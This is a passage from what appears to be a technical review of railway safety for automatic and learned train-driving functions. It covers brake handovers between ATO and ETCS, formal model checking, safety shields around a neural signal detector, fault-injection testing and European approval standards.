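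The designers wanted the driving module to need only "basic integrity", the least demanding safety level, so that it would remain compatible with trains that have a driver. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that this is enough. They started from the worst accident each failure could cause, then allowed for independent protection, such as ETCS braking a train that goes too fast. For the function that regulates traction and braking, they still arrived at a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, whereas basic integrity allows 10⁻⁵ or more.

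For a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, the stricter limit allows one failure every two years, and the looser one allows 50 a year. The analysis suggests three ways to keep the driving module simple: documenting existing protection, adding new independent protection, or having the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs.

One listed hazard is a train that moves when it should be secured, for instance while passengers board or staff couple two trains. Protection is fairly strong, since ETCS, the train control and management system (TCMS, the computer that coordinates the train's equipment) and the brake control unit can each apply the holding brake at standstill. But the TCMS releases this brake as soon as there is enough traction to stop the train from rolling back. A mistaken traction command can therefore release the brake, even if the driving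 module is not allowed to request its release. An interlock blocks traction while any door is open, but this does not help during coupling if the doors are closed.

This affects the earlier proposal that traction must be zero before a latch releases the brake. A train on a slope needs traction before its last brake is released, so the release should have two stages. First, the latch releases the emergency brake while traction is zero and the holding brake is on. A separate start command then builds up traction until the holding brake can be released.

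| Design | Role of learning | Who commands the brake | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe.trAIn, as described by Fraunhofer IKS | Detects obstacles | Outside the detector's safety case | Outside the detector's safety case |
| Haxthausen and colleagues | One of two perception channels | The kernel | The kernel |
| Hénon | Proposes a path, which a controller checks | The train's control system | The train's control system |
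| Foreste and colleagues | Not part of the analysed modules | The driving module in normal running; ETCS, the TCMS or the brake control unit for protection | For the holding brake, the TCMS once traction is sufficient |

Foreste and colleagues worked upwards from the failures of single functions. They point out that this method can miss hazards that belong to no single function, and a trip forgotten between two working controllers is one of these. To find such hazards, a second analysis would have to start from an operation, such as crossing a border with the brake on. The results also need to reach the designers. An earlier project had identified safety problems with the driving module in version 0.3.0 of the specification, but its safety experts had little contact with the designers, and some of the problems remained in version 1.0.0.

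### When ATO fails or takes over

If ETCS registers its connection to ATO as inactive while the train is in automatic driving mode, ETCS changes to whichever of its other modes applies. According to ERA, the ATO equipment enters a failure state when a fault stops it from working, and the driver's display shows "ATO Failure". If possible, a warning sounds for 5 seconds. The driver then follows procedures set by the supplier and the railway company.

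The change of mode keeps ETCS supervision in place but does not by itself preserve a brake command from ATO. Whether that command persists depends on the ATO specification (ERA's *ERTMS/ATO*, 2023) and on how the train's brake equipment responds to a missing input.

If the brake command ends when the connection fails, the consequences depend on why ATO was braking. If it was braking for a speed limit, ETCS supervises the same limit and will intervene if necessary. But ETCS has no information about an obstacle that only a camera has detected. Suppose ATO is braking a train from 30 m/s at 1 m/s² for a car on a level crossing 450 m ahead, and the movement authority extends well beyond the crossing. If the connection fails after 5 seconds, the train is travelling at 25 m/s with 312.5 m to go. Without another brake command, it reaches the car 12.5 seconds later at 90 km/h, and nothing triggers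 an ETCS intervention.

A driver who reacts within 3 seconds has 237.5 m left and can still stop by braking at 1.3 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². In grades 3 and 4, nobody is in the cab to react. An obstacle report should therefore go to the device that holds the brake, as in the kernel design, or set a latch as soon as ATO begins to brake for the obstacle.

The rule for starting ATO protects against the opposite handover. ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)* specifies that ATO can engage only if ETCS is not commanding the emergency or full service brake, and neither the driver nor another system is applying the emergency brake. ATO therefore cannot take over a train during an emergency stop. The train's data must also be valid, and the train must not be in a zone where ATO is prohibited. If a learned driving function ever replaced ordinary ATO, the same conditions could apply unchanged, because conventional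 equipment evaluates them.

ERA (2024) states that ATO "is not a safety critical system" and assigns any safety requirements to other equipment, such as ETCS or the TCMS. This position is reasonable when a driver watches the track. For driverless trains, the R2DATO result suggests that it holds only if designers add enough independent protection.

Automatic driving still needed a person in freight trials, even with ordinary control rules. DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* describes runs with a heavily loaded train in which test drivers intervened because deficiencies in the automatic control raised safety concerns. None of the works discussed here, including this one, reports a learned train function losing a brake command. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because most of them are designs, analyses and simulations, and none is a survey of accidents.

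### Proving that a handover is safe

Engineers can check a handover protocol with a model checker, a program that works through every state a simplified model can reach. For the protocol proposed earlier, a small model could record the current step (8 possibilities), whether the latch is on, whether each controller knows about a trip, whether a message is absent, current or out of date, and whether the train has stopped. That gives at most

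8 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 384 states.

Recording which of seven speed restrictions the new controller has received multiplies the number of combinations by 2⁷, to 49,152. A computer can still check them all easily, but a test team would probably miss some of the unusual ones.

The engineers must also write down the properties that should always hold. For a handover, the main ones are that the brake stays on until the release condition holds, that at most one controller can request a release, and that the new controller never takes charge with an outdated record. Another property should require that the handover eventually finishes if messages get through, because otherwise a protocol that stops every train forever would pass. If a property fails, the model checker prints the sequence of events that led to the failure.

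A neural network is too complicated to include in such a model, but the model can instead allow any command from the network at any moment. If the brake still stays on in every reachable state, the result holds for every possible network, including one that engineers retrain later. This proves that the network cannot release the brake wrongly. It does not prove that the network will detect an obstacle, because the model also allows for a network that never sends a command.

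The European 4SECURail project formally modelled a real railway handover, in which one radio block centre passes a train to the next. The models describe how the two centres set up and supervise their connection, so they are evidence about the communication link. A working link does not ensure that the second centre has every speed restriction in its working memory. In the Welsh incident, the server's links were working but the restrictions were missing. A model of the connection alone could not have exposed that fault, but one that included the server's separate threads and allowed one of them to stop could have.

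### A formal model with a real network

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected a formal model to a real image-recognition network. The model described a train moving through a small shunting yard and was written in B, a mathematical notation long used in railway software. At each step, the program chose a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals, and the network checked it for a signal.

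The researchers tested two safeguards. A certificate checker used conventional image processing to check each detected signal and rejected those it could not confirm. A shield, which had the signals' locations, stopped the train if the network found no signal where one was expected. They ran 500 simulations of each combination.

| Safeguards | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a safety-critical situation |
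|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Shield, with the checker ignoring stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |

The 100% in the top row is misleading because the train stopped almost at once. The network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist. With the shield, the train could travel through the yard, but about one run in six ended in a situation that could have caused an accident.

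Adding the checker to the shield made the results much worse because the checker sometimes rejected a real stop signal, leaving the train with no reason to brake. CLEARSY's controller fails in the safer direction, since a rejected path gives a free distance of zero. When Gruteser and colleagues stopped applying the checker to stop signals, the share of safe runs rose from 63.0% to 80.4%. The remaining difference from the shield alone is small enough to be due to chance. A check on a learned detector should therefore be able to withdraw permission to move without being able to remove a reason to stop.

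The model also never cancelled a permission to move that had become out of date. Once the network had correctly detected a signal that permitted movement, the shield no longer required a detection there. If the signal then changed to stop and the network missed the change, or the checker rejected the new detection, the train could run past the signal. A time limit on each detection would help, because the train would then need a new one shortly before it reached the signal.

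The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because they depend on one network from 2024. The images also came from recorded videos, so the test did not simulate a real journey. A better network would miss fewer signals, but the outdated permission would remain because it comes from the shield's rule. Gruteser and colleagues planned to improve the shield and connect the model to a more realistic simulator.

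### Conformity tests and injected faults

Manufacturers have to show in a laboratory that an ETCS on-board unit follows the specification. The laboratory supplies simulated balise messages, radio messages and speed readings, and compares the unit's reactions with the expected ones. The standard test sequences include changes of level and mode, and a separate set of tests covers the connection to an STM. These tests are good at finding units that apply a rule differently, because the specification gives a correct reaction to each input.

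A learned component has no such list of correct reactions to every possible image. A laboratory can instead inject faults into the component's output and test whether the conventional equipment handles them. Foreste and colleagues examined every output of their modules for five kinds of failure: acting when it should not, not acting when it should, acting too early, acting too late and acting incorrectly. The same five categories can be used to plan fault tests at a handover.

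| Kind of fault | Example during a handover | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when it should not | The network requests a brake release while the train is moving | The brake stays on |
| Does not act | The network sends nothing after it takes charge | The latch applies the brake within the time limit |
| Acts early | The network commands traction before the transfer | The train ignores the command |
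| Acts late | An obstacle report arrives 2 seconds old | The receiver detects its age and assumes the train is 2 seconds closer |
| Acts incorrectly | The reported obstacle distance jumps from 300 m to 900 m | The train keeps using 300 m until further readings confirm the change |

The laboratory should repeat each test at every step of the protocol, with the brake released, partly applied and fully applied. Five faults, eight steps and three brake states make 120 tests, and running them at five speeds makes 600. An automated laboratory can run all 600 and repeat them after every software change.

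Such tests can show that the protection around the network works, but not that the network itself fails rarely enough. To demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to run for about 30 million hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 trains described above would take six years to do this. Strictly, any retraining restarts the count. This is the best practical argument for giving the strictest requirements to conventional equipment.

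### What approval requires

European railways assess a significant change under a common safety method, set out in Regulation 402/2013. A project can show that it follows an established code of practice, compare itself with a similar system already accepted as safe, or estimate the risk explicitly. The R2DATO analysis of driverless trains on open lines had to estimate most of the risks explicitly. ETCS served as a complete code of practice for excess speed and for the end of the movement authority, but most other codes assume a driver. The analysis found no comparable system to use as a reference, since driverless metros differ too much in their surroundings and operation.

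Some railway rules, such as those for passenger alarms, assume that the train has a driver. If the driver does not acknowledge an alarm within 10 seconds, the train brakes. In a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre instead. If the connection were lost, nobody could acknowledge the alarm, and a burning train could stop in a tunnel. Foreste and colleagues recommend checking the European technical specifications clause by clause for such assumptions.

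The railway software standard is EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Hénon cites both for the requirement that each part of the software match its detailed specification. A trained network has no such specification, because its behaviour comes from data. Haxthausen and colleagues, writing while EN 50128 was still current, report that the railway standards expressly excluded AI components above SIL 1, but train protection needs SIL 4. They add that removing the exclusion would not be enough, because the standards also lacked any method for judging whether training data are complete and unbiased.

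They therefore applied part of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, to their own design. The standard requires a documented set of test images that covers all the conditions in which the train will run. They concluded that freight trains and metros built this way could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not. This was a thought experiment, and they did not calculate the remaining risk, as full conformity would require.

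More general guidance comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in 2024. It classifies uses of AI by how much they affect a safety decision, and AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can deal with them. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. Its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. safe.trAIn contributed to two German specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terms for AI in railways and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 on describing the conditions in which an AI system may operate. Several technical inspection bodies (TÜVs) also assessed the project's safety concept. Fraunhofer IKS calls this a conceptual assessment, so it did not approve a detector for service.

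The EU AI Act affects main-line trains only indirectly. It lists the railway interoperability directive among the product laws that keep their own approval systems, so most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to a train's safety components. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new technical rules under that directive. When those requirements reach an obstacle detector on a main-line train therefore depends on when the Commission revises the railway specifications, not on the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI. Until then, a manufacturer has to make its case under the common safety method and the existing railway standards.
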